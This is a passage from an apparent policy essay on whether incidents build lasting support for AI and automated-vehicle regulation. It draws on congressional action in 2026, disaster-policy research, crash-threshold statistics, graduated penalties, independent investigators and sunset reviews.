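The bills will expire when the present Congress ends in early January, and members would then have to reintroduce them. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the transport committee, has said he will not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement on AI was elusive and that Trump opposed regulation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described two senators from different parties, Josh Hawley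 and Richard Blumenthal, pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. On December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen still found no new laws.

### Do incidents build lasting support?

A visible incident may not create the lasting support that people who want stricter oversight often hope for. AAA's polls on self-driving cars suggest that fear caused by a crash can fade within a few years. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But a poll taken during a period of alarm can't show how long the alarm will last, and nearly everyone can favour "guardrails" without agreeing on any specific rule.

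Three Mile Island and aviation are better evidence for this hope, but mostly institutions survived in those cases. The examples also suffer from selection bias, since people still write about the nuclear inspectors and the NTSB because they survived, while few remember the Air Safety Board. Nobody has tracked a complete set of rules made after accidents and compared the share that survived with the share for similar rules made in calmer times.

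The opposing claim is that outrage produces rules aimed at the last incident, and that opponents repeal those rules once the public has moved on. The best evidence that rules are aimed at the last incident comes from disasters. Birkland (2009) describes how mass-casualty attacks and disasters create political pressure to "do something". The United States remade much of its emergency management after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, and then responded badly to Hurricane Katrina four years later. The co-pilot rule was also badly aimed, but its opponents have failed to repeal it.

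Outright repeal also seems less common than quieter weakening. NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order but lengthened the deadlines and stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes. The NRC kept its emergency-planning rule but stopped letting a county block a licence. Counting only repealed laws will miss most of these changes, some of which may be improvements.

Timing probably matters more for AI than it did for reactors. Downs's second stage, when people are alarmed but have not yet considered what fixing the problem would require, may last only months. If Congress takes a year to agree on a bill, many of the people who were alarmed in September 2026 may have lost interest, but the companies that would pay for it will still be following it.

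### Designing rules that can last

A regulator can decide before any accident what will trigger a review. This makes a response less dependent on whether there is a video, and it protects a company from officials who are under pressure to act. The difficulty is choosing the number. Suppose that a robotaxi fleet normally has five injury crashes a month. If crashes happen independently, the chance of at least k crashes in a month with an average of λ is

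P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ<sub>i=0</sub><sup>k−1</sup> e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>i</sup> / i!

| Crashes in a month that trigger a review | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of a review in a given month if the crash rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | About one every 31 months | 54% |
| 13 or more | About one every 41 years | 21% |

The lower threshold wastes more time, and the higher one leaves a dangerous fleet on the road for longer. Cruise's single crash would not have triggered either one, because it mattered for what the car did afterwards. The California law on frontier AI also has fixed thresholds, and the attack on Hugging Face fell below them. Officials therefore need some power to act on events nobody foresaw, which brings back part of the discretion the threshold was supposed to remove.

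Penalties that increase in steps make it easier to respond in proportion. In August 2023, after one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, the California DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise agreed, though the smaller fleet didn't prevent the October crash. A regulator that can only suspend a company or leave it alone may wait too long, then do something so drastic that the company fights it in court. But a rich company can treat small penalties as a cost of doing business, so increasing them in steps works only if the company believes the regulator will impose the harshest one.

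Independent investigators can find out what happened while the public is still arguing about blame. The NTSB already does this for some automated-vehicle crashes, but AI has no equivalent with legal powers. The evaluators Amodei proposes would instead work inside a company before anything went wrong. They might notice problems sooner, but could grow too close to the people they work beside. An outside board would need its own engineers, who are expensive, and legal access to logs and models that companies consider secret. It would also have to publish preliminary findings within weeks, because full investigations are slow. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on Herzberg's death, longer than many AI models stay in use.

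Scheduled review can correct a poorly targeted rule. If Congress had required a study of the co-pilot rule after five years, the FAA would have had to show whether the rule prevented accidents. But review also gives opponents a date to prepare for, probably at a time when the public has lost interest. If a rule expires unless it is renewed, opponents can end it just by delaying the decision. If it stays in force by default, supporters can use the same tactic to keep it, even if it is useless.

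The same choice applies to limits on the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state AI laws for three years. An automatic end would return power to the states if federal rules proved inadequate. But companies would not know which rules they will face in the fourth year, and a state could have to wait two years or more to respond to a new kind of incident that occurs in the first.
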